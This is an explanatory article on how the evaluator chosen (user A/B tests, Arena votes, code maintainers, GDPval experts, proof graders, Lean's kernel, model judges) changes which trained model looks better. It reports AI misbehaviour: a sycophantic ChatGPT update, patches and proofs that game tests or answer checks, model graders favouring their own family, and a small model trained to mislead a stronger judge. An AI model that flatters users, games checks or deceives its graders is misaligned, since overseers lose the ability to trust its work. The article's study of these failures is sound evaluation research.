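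Accounts of the decision differ in emphasis. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by the New York Times, says the chosen version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritize engagement. Lambert, writing shortly after the incident, attributed it to an error in training and evaluation rather than a deliberate attempt to increase engagement. On either account, the testers who talked with the model at length noticed a problem that did not show up in the user metrics.

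OpenAI said it would change both its tests and its rules for making decisions:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even when A/B results were good.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more, and some updates would first go to users who volunteered to try them and give direct feedback.

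The second change, a rule that lets expert judgment overrule favorable user metrics, matters most when choosing an evaluator. Unlike a new sycophancy test, it could also stop exploits that nobody has written a test for yet.

### When people's preferences are the target

Human votes are hard to replace when the comparison is meant to measure which model people prefer. A reward model or a model judge can only predict those votes, so if its prediction differs from the votes of a representative sample, the prediction is wrong.

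Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used votes in this way. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the same responses. For each reward model, they trained a separate copy of the language model on pairs of responses, each containing the highest-scoring response and another one. The rest of the training was the same, so differences between the nine finished models came from the reward models or from chance.

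The team put these models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. The team collected 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models, and converted them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula.

The starting model was rated 1178 (95% interval 1168 to 1187), and the best of the nine trained models was rated 1216 (1206 to 1226). On Arena's scale, that lead means voters would choose the trained model over the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, but the differences were too small to be sure that training had made them worse. One of the four was trained with the largest reward model in the study, which had 340 billion parameters.

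Automatic evaluations would not have given the same ranking. Among these reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, an established benchmark, tended to produce models with lower ratings. The best predictor of the ratings was how often a reward model agreed with individual human votes in an earlier collection. Measures based on correct answers predicted the ratings less well, which Frick and colleagues say is because correctness and human preference do not always coincide.

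Style accounted for some of that difference. After the team adjusted the Arena ratings for style, agreement with earlier votes predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before. The choice between adjusted and unadjusted ratings depends on whether the evaluation is meant to count presentation, and neither would replace a direct check of correctness.

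The experiment compared only preference-trained models. Adding an outcome-trained model would raise a further problem, because 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from Arena. The preference-trained models were trained on the kind of request that voters make, while an outcome-trained model would probably have been trained on mathematics or code. If it received a lower rating, the cause could be the unfamiliar prompts as much as the different reward. Yin and colleagues' chat results have the same problem.

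Arena voters, like the users in OpenAI's A/B test, judge replies to their own prompts and vote immediately. Their votes are a good measure of what people like at that moment. To learn whether people still value a model's advice weeks later, a developer would have to ask them again after they had acted on it. Raters need time and a way to check claims that can be true or false. Including some questions with known answers would show how often raters accept each model's mistakes, and the analysis could then correct for this.

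## Expert graders: maintainers reviewing code that passed its tests

When the aim is code that a software project would accept, the project's maintainers are the natural judges because they decide which changes go in. They also know the code and its conventions, unlike the student raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But maintainers disagree with one another, hold firm views on style, and can review only a few patches.

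In March 2026, Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how maintainers judge patches that pass the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these patches, even after the researchers adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. The study compared five commercial models, but the same method could also be used to compare an outcome-trained model with a preference-trained one.

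### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three Python projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from existing runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models released in 2024 and 2025.

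For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. The maintainer also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close the patch was to being mergeable. Maintainers worked on GitHub, as they do in real reviews, and did not know who had written each patch. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Two of METR's other decisions helped the AI patches. It asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write any, and it deleted leftover debugging files.

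METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. This assumption would be unfair to the models if the tests were too strict, as OpenAI's audit found for many of the benchmark's harder problems. When maintainers looked at 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, they found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

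### Adjusting for strict reviewers

A low acceptance rate could mean that maintainers request changes to almost everything. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some patches were written by humans, but not that these had already been accepted. They accepted only about 68% of the human patches. Most of the rejected ones were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable.

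METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model accepted as often as the human patches would score 100%. Test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. Rescaling reduced the average gap between test scores and acceptance rates from 34.9 points to 24.2. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of problems and had patches accepted on about 22.7%, which rescales to 33.4%.

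The 68% is based on only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published intervals don't include. The gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. In either case, the tests considerably overstate how much of the models' work the maintainers would merge.

Rescaling matters less when comparing two models. Dividing both acceptance rates by 0.68 makes the difference between them about 1.5 times as large, but it can't change which model is ahead. The human patches show only how strict the maintainers are with human work, so the control would not reveal whether they were stricter with one model's good patches than with the other's.

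### What the maintainers saw that the tests missed

Maintainers requested changes for three main reasons. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs. Others fixed it but broke something elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were verbose, hard to maintain or out of line with the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, so style does not explain the whole gap. The patches with these errors are false positives of the hidden tests, like the ones that Yao and colleagues found by writing new tests.

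The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

That weakness was enough to change the ranking. METR converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time.

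| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last when maintainers judge the code. The individual figures are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, and METR considers only the overall finding, that test scores overstate performance, reliable. The study doesn't connect GPT-5's result to the kind of reward it was trained on. But a team comparing two training methods could see a similar reversal if one method produced working code that maintainers disliked.

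The evidence on progress over time is weaker. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). On the scikit-learn problems, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

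METR does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. In real projects, agents' patches go through several rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human code.

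The problems were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines. In an earlier study of 18 tasks, where the human fixes averaged more than 500 lines, METR (2025) also counted missing tests and poor documentation as reasons not to merge. Evaluators who use maintainers to compare models therefore have to state which parts of the maintainers' usual standard apply.

### Criteria written before the review

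Maintainers can also write down their standards before any model attempts the task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, describes a benchmark built this way. More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Tests and scripts check behavior, while a language model grades most questions of quality.

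One task asked for a new function to print all warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The result on screen was the same, so the patch would have passed a hidden test of the output, but it failed a blocker. A maintainer has a good reason to reject it, because if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the lines of one warning would end up in different places.

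A language model that grades patches against one maintainer's written criteria applies the same rules to both models' work, and it doesn't grade more harshly late in the day, as a tired reviewer might. But the criteria reflect only that maintainer's taste, and the grading model may have its own biases.

For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, maintainers made the benchmark harder by setting larger tasks and stricter requirements. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the previous version scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on this one. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both, while SWE-2 fell from third of the six to last. Because the tasks and requirements changed together, the scores don't show which change widened the gaps between the models.

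### Bad patches that maintainers accept

The METR study measured how often maintainers reject patches that pass tests, but maintainers also accept patches that don't achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen produced a real improvement on their main workload, while nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. The tests that came with the patches were little help in catching such failures, since in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the original, slow code.

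Following merged patches over time can expose such errors. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged patches from agents and found that their odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those of human patches in the same projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that the rate of reverts, which undo a change completely, varied by agent. Projects reverted patches from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human patches, and patches from Devin, Cognition's agent, about 1.3 times as often. The rates for the other three agents did not differ measurably from the human rate.

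These figures can't replace a controlled review, because people give different agents different work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which inspected 717 agent submissions by hand, also concluded that merge rates reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working. Giving both models the same problems and the same reviewers, as METR did, removes most of that difficulty.

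### GDPval and blind comparison by professionals

Experts can also judge finished work outside software. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or designing a slide presentation. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour. The team collected three attempts per model on every task and had three experts grade each attempt.

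Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human work 47.6% of the time. It was particularly strong on appearance, such as page formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Because a single win rate combines appearance and accuracy, a team interested only in accuracy could have used it to pick the wrong model.

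Presentation also affected the experts' verdicts on a single model's work. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, mainly by looking at each page as an image, its win rate rose by about 5 points. The share of its slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The researchers also told GPT-5 to make sure the content was correct, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

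Later GDPval scores are much higher. OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, and by November 2026 the company was using an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). However, a GDPval score does not necessarily come from human experts, because the grader may be human or automatic, according to OpenAI's chief economist in ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026).

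### How much experts disagree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automatic grader based on GPT-5. Other experts separately reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings.

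Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work is truly better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which matches the 70.8% agreement rate when p is about 0.82. If one model's work is truly better on 60% of tasks, a single expert per task would prefer it on about 56%. Under the same assumptions, the automatic grader would be right about 74% of the time, so its agreement rate is five points lower than the experts' but its accuracy is eight points lower. If the experts share a preference for attractive slides, any agreement this produces is wrongly counted as accuracy.

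The automatic grader also agreed less with the experts on work by strong OpenAI models than on work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favor their own responses. In a comparison between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, that bias would affect the two models differently. A newer study, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), found that a Gemini judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, or 72%. This rate appears to match agreement between experts, though with only 32 comparisons its margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

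Experts can agree more often on narrower questions. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which uses rubrics written by finance and law professionals, two experts agreed on 79.6% of individual judgments. The tasks and the measure of agreement differ from GDPval's, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.

Graders may also agree often because almost every case gets the same verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged individual comments from reviews of research papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct and 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. But they considered most comments correct, so two scientists would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance.

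Expert graders can disagree with each other by more than the effect under study. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared agents with and without added instructions for a medical analysis. Experts rated the agents with instructions 0.39 points higher, but two experts rating the same output differed by 0.67 points on average. The paper presents its result as exploratory, which seems right.

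### Which errors favor one model

A strict panel that reviews both models' work only shrinks the measured gap between them, as would any judge that is equally accurate on both models. But a strict reviewer who happens to see more of one model's patches can bias the comparison against that model. In METR's study, test and maintainer results differed by 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so a strict reviewer can't be distinguished from a strict project.

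Random disagreement also affects both models and mostly adds noise, as does fatigue if the patches are in random order. METR checked whether maintainers' strictness changed as they saw different patches for the same problem. Acceptance rose by 1.6 points per round of reviews, with a standard error of 3.7, so there was no sign that maintainers grew stricter. The test could have missed a decline of up to about 6 points per round.

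House style is more likely to favor one model. Suppose each model writes working patches for 60 of 100 problems. Maintainers reject 10 of the preference-trained model's working patches for poor quality and 25 of the outcome-trained model's, so they accept 50 and 35. The 15-point lead is real if the target quality is code that a project would merge, but it is entirely differential bias if the target quality is functional correctness. A team that records the reasons for rejection, as METR did, can count the quality-only rejections as working patches and get 60 for both models. This correction is imperfect because a reviewer who stops reading messy code may miss a bug in it.

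Style might not favor the preference-trained model. Preference training may encourage readable code, but it can also make responses longer, as it did in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and maintainers objected to verbose code. None of these expert studies compared the two kinds of training, so they don't show which model a style bias would favor.

Reviewers may also recognize whose work they are judging. METR's maintainers could have noticed habits typical of AI code, or remembered the human patches, which were already in their projects. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two versions of one base model would be harder to tell apart, unless preference training had given one a habit such as praising its own work. Deleting the message that comes with a patch would remove many of these clues.

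Sometimes the best-qualified experts can't be blind. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Bias alone is unlikely to explain scores that low, but a design with two papers and one model could not distinguish between two similar models. Blind review has problems too. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, disagreed on about a quarter of the submissions they both reviewed.

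Small samples limit every design that relies on experts. If maintainers accepted one model's patches on 35% of 95 problems and another's on 50%, and the two sets of verdicts were treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so a 15-point lead would be only just detectable.

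## Mathematics: final answers, graded reasoning and formal proofs

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with a reference answer, and an expert can grade the reasoning. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a program can also check every step. These methods can give different results for the same two models. Yin and colleagues' outcome-trained and preference-trained models nearly tied on MATH500, but they were scored only on final answers.

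### Grade-school problems marked two ways

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran an early comparison of training signals. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the team trained it on those that ended in the right answer, then repeated the cycle. The other version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written for the dataset, which the researchers call process-based training. Its signal came from human work instead of an answer check, but this was not preference training because nobody chose between responses.

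The team used two error measures. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a model got wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, human annotators reviewed 200 correctly answered problems per model. They compared the model's solution with the dataset's and marked its first major mistake. Two annotators checked each solution, and the main trace error figure is the average of their verdicts.

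| Training signal | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) | Trace error if both annotators must find a mistake | Trace error if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9 | 31.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 18.0 |

The two models' final-answer accuracy differs by only 1.2 points, but the outcome-trained model made mistakes in its steps nearly twice as often. It gave a right answer with no wrong step on about 61.4% of problems, against 68.8% for the other model, a gap of more than 7 points. A developer building a homework tutor would choose differently from one who needed only final answers.

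In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question asks how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12, which is the right answer, so an answer check gives the solution full marks.

The evidence for the difference in reasoning is moderately strong. The outcome-trained model did worse whether one annotator or both had to find a mistake. But with 200 problems per model, the 8.4-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the 3.1-point gap under the stricter rule, which required both annotators to find a mistake, could be due to chance. The annotators may also have favored the process-trained model, because the solution they were given for comparison came from the same dataset the model had learned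 to imitate. Steps that resembled that solution would have been easier to follow and accept.

Outcome labels did not always lead to poor reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained another model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and used its scores instead of the answer check to select solutions for training. When this scorer also picked the solutions at test time, trace error was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the model trained on the answer check. Although the scorer was trained only on whether final answers were correct, its predictions matched people's labels of individual steps 85% of the time and the answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

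### Whether a model uses the reasoning it writes

Annotators can tell whether a written step is correct, but not whether the model relied on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's reliance on its reasoning separately from whether a reader could follow that reasoning to an answer.

To calculate their first measure, causal importance, the researchers stop the model after each token of its reasoning, make it answer immediately, and compare the probability of its eventual answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference across all these points, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the probability of the answer 42 is 95% before the model has written anything, and it stays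 at 95% throughout, the reasoning scores zero.

For the second measure, sufficiency, the researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another language model, GPT-4o mini, to predict it twice, once with the question and once without. The score is the share of cases in which the two predictions match. This is a lenient test, since reasoning can skip steps and still point to one answer.

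The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked problems that includes geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and an intersection. On the matrix task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

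The model apparently did not need to reason on many of these tasks. On those where both measures had ended below 0.15, a version that Yu and colleagues trained to answer immediately scored about 5 points higher, on average, than the version that reasoned first. On the remaining tasks, the version that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate. So on tasks where both measures were low, the written reasoning an expert would mark had little to do with the answer. This matters when judging whether explanations are trustworthy, but hardly at all when measuring the share of right answers. The study included no preference-trained model and used models of at most seven billion parameters, so it doesn't show which kind of training leads to better reasoning.

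Training on 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65 on eight tasks where both had been close to zero. Adding either measure to the outcome reward also raised that measure without lowering accuracy. A model rewarded for sufficiency could raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained under a stricter version of the measure that removes paraphrases of the question.

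### Olympiad proofs marked by experts and by models

Checking the final answer isn't enough when the task is to prove something. In 2025, reasoning models rivaled the best human contestants in competitions that require only numerical answers. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 such models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. The four graders had each been a member of a national olympiad team or a finalist in team selection, and two of them marked each proof out of seven using a prepared scheme.

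The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. The team added five models after the first round of marking and could not fully anonymize their proofs, so the graders knew something about where those proofs came from. The four highest-scoring models were all in this group, but bias in their favor could not explain why the others scored so low.

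Some of the mistakes seem to come from training on answer checks. Such training usually requires the model to put its final answer in a box so a program can find it. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed only 2. Models also checked a pattern on small cases and asserted that it always held, which often gives the right number but isn't a proof. The study compared commercial models that differ in many ways, so it can't establish that outcome rewards caused the low marks.

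Petrov and colleagues then asked three language models to mark the proofs, giving each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. The table shows average totals out of 42 for five of the models that wrote proofs.

| Author of the proofs | Experts | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
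| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 21.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times the marks that the experts did, and gave its highest score to QwQ, one of the weakest models. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the experts overall but was less even-handed. Across all 11 models, it marked proofs by OpenAI's four models an average of 8.5 points too high and the others 2.8 points too high, a differential bias of 5.7 points. As a result, it ranked o1-pro above DeepSeek-R1, although the experts had given DeepSeek-R1 about ten times as many points as o1-pro. The experts found the proofs by o3-mini and o1-pro unusually clear and well organized, so o4-mini may have been giving higher marks for presentation rather than favoring OpenAI's models as such.

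AI has since surpassed those scores. Four months later, a Google DeepMind model earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose president confirmed the result (*DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold*, The Independent, 2025). By November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Marking proofs remains difficult because the mistakes are now in research papers that few people can check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a refereeing system that runs on frontier language models. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints from OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held. OSVerify also found an error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired, and the error invalidated it. Three earlier reviews by ChatGPT and Codex had found nothing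 wrong. These are selected examples and don't give an error rate for any reviewer, but they show that a proof can pass several reviews by models from the same family as the model that wrote it and still be wrong.

### Formal proof checkers

No one has to be persuaded that a formal proof is correct, because a program can check it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from what came before. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives a simple example in the slides for *Lean*. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply k. The kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2.

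A confident tone or tidy layout doesn't affect Lean's kernel, so it checks proofs from both models by the same standard. Its false positive rate should be close to zero for both. Lean has had bugs, but *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

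False rejections are more likely to favor one model. Petrov and colleagues point out that a small slip can make a checker reject a mostly sound proof, and that formal proofs make little use of a model's skill with ordinary language. Suppose two models can each find a correct argument for 50 of 100 theorems. The outcome-trained model has practiced Lean and turns 45 of its arguments into valid code, while the preference-trained model manages 20. The resulting 25-point lead is real if the target quality is writing formal proofs, but it is entirely differential bias if the target is finding correct arguments. Having a separate model translate both sets of arguments into Lean would reduce the problem, provided the translator didn't fill in gaps.

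The kernel also can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* documents a collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A review in September 2026 found serious mistakes in several of them:

- The objects in the Hodge conjecture's statement had no complex points, so the statement was true for the empty reason that it asserted nothing about any real case.
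- A two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the existence part of the Yang–Mills statement, which should describe a theory in four dimensions.
- An encoding error in the P versus NP statement put every problem in the class NP.

A model could have given a short proof of a badly stated problem, and the kernel would have accepted it, just as weak tests can accept a faulty program. This matters most when the checker also supplies the training reward, because rewarding every accepted proof can train the model to exploit faulty statements. Testing on new theorems would not remove this bias if the same faulty method produced their formal statements. Reusing the kernel is less of a concern than reusing a test suite, because the kernel makes very few errors that a model could learn to exploit. The evaluation still has to reject proofs that contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or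 that add their own axioms.

### The Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to read. The communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement in English.

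The communities confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

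Only the first of the four checks required mathematical judgment, and people had made that judgment well before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July 2025, as part of their work on Mathlib. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. A team comparing two models can get the same protection by having experts approve the formal statements before either model sees them.

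The formal checks settled that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't show why. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge described releasing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". If the target quality were an explanation that other mathematicians could learn from, human readers would have to judge it, because the kernel's check doesn't measure that.

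The Yang–Mills proof needed more human judgment because its statement was harder to pin down. Solving the problem requires rigorously constructing a quantum theory that physicists use to describe the nuclear forces, and proving that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's models produced a written proof of the first part on September 9, 2026, and a Lean version on October 16, according to a company announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). A committee of five outside physicists, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, then reviewed the work.

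Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists on the committee checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Lean's kernel had checked the logic, and the committee did not referee the argument line by line. The physicists accepted the result on November 10, while saying of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

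That meaning is still in dispute. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence. The official problem description accepts that form only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the description with Edward Witten, was on the committee that accepted the result, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". The dispute is over whether the theorem is the one the prize requires, so running the proof through more checkers would not resolve it.

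## A stronger model as judge, and how a trained model misled it

Lean's kernel can't grade a short story or a travel plan, and experts have time to grade only a few responses, so researchers comparing models on such tasks often ask a stronger language model to judge them. Strong judges do well on ordinary responses, but they can fail badly when a model has been trained against a related judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a small model learned to mislead a much stronger one. Its responses also misled a second judge that wasn't used in the training.

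### What strong judges do well

Model judges are fast and cheap enough to score a model's responses throughout training. Liu and colleagues repeatedly scored their models' responses to 1,000 prompts. At five minutes per response, a person would need 250 hours to score three models once.

Strong judges also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, according to the research reviewed in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026). The same review notes that even the best judges deviate systematically from human judgments. Choosing a more capable judge does not eliminate these deviations, according to *PromptOps* (2026).

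Model judges can be very consistent when the request is identical. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared pairs of statements for political science research. It picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests. But when the researchers swapped the order of the statements, 8.5% to 8.8% of the verdicts changed.

Small judges can be far more sensitive to order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four open models with at most eight billion parameters. Swapping the two responses changed 32% to 50% of verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, and 17% to 38% on MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, so a team that only repeated its requests would have thought these judges were reliable. On the JudgeBench pairs where order mattered, the judges' first verdicts were right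 about half the time.

The direction of the order effect depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the later response, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral. Order matters most when two responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Two versions of one base model will often produce such responses.

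Suppose the order of the responses decides 10% of a judge's verdicts, always in favor of the second response. If a team always shows the preference-trained model's response second, that model wins all of those comparisons instead of the half it would win in random order, which adds 5 percentage points to its win rate. Judging every pair in both orders removes the advantage.

The order of items in the grading prompt can matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, the open OpenAI reasoning model that Liu and colleagues used as their strong judge. It was the least order-biased judge in the study, but the response it ranked first still changed in 21% to 38% of cases when the researchers balanced the order of items instead of keeping it fixed.

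### Training against judges that imitate a stronger one

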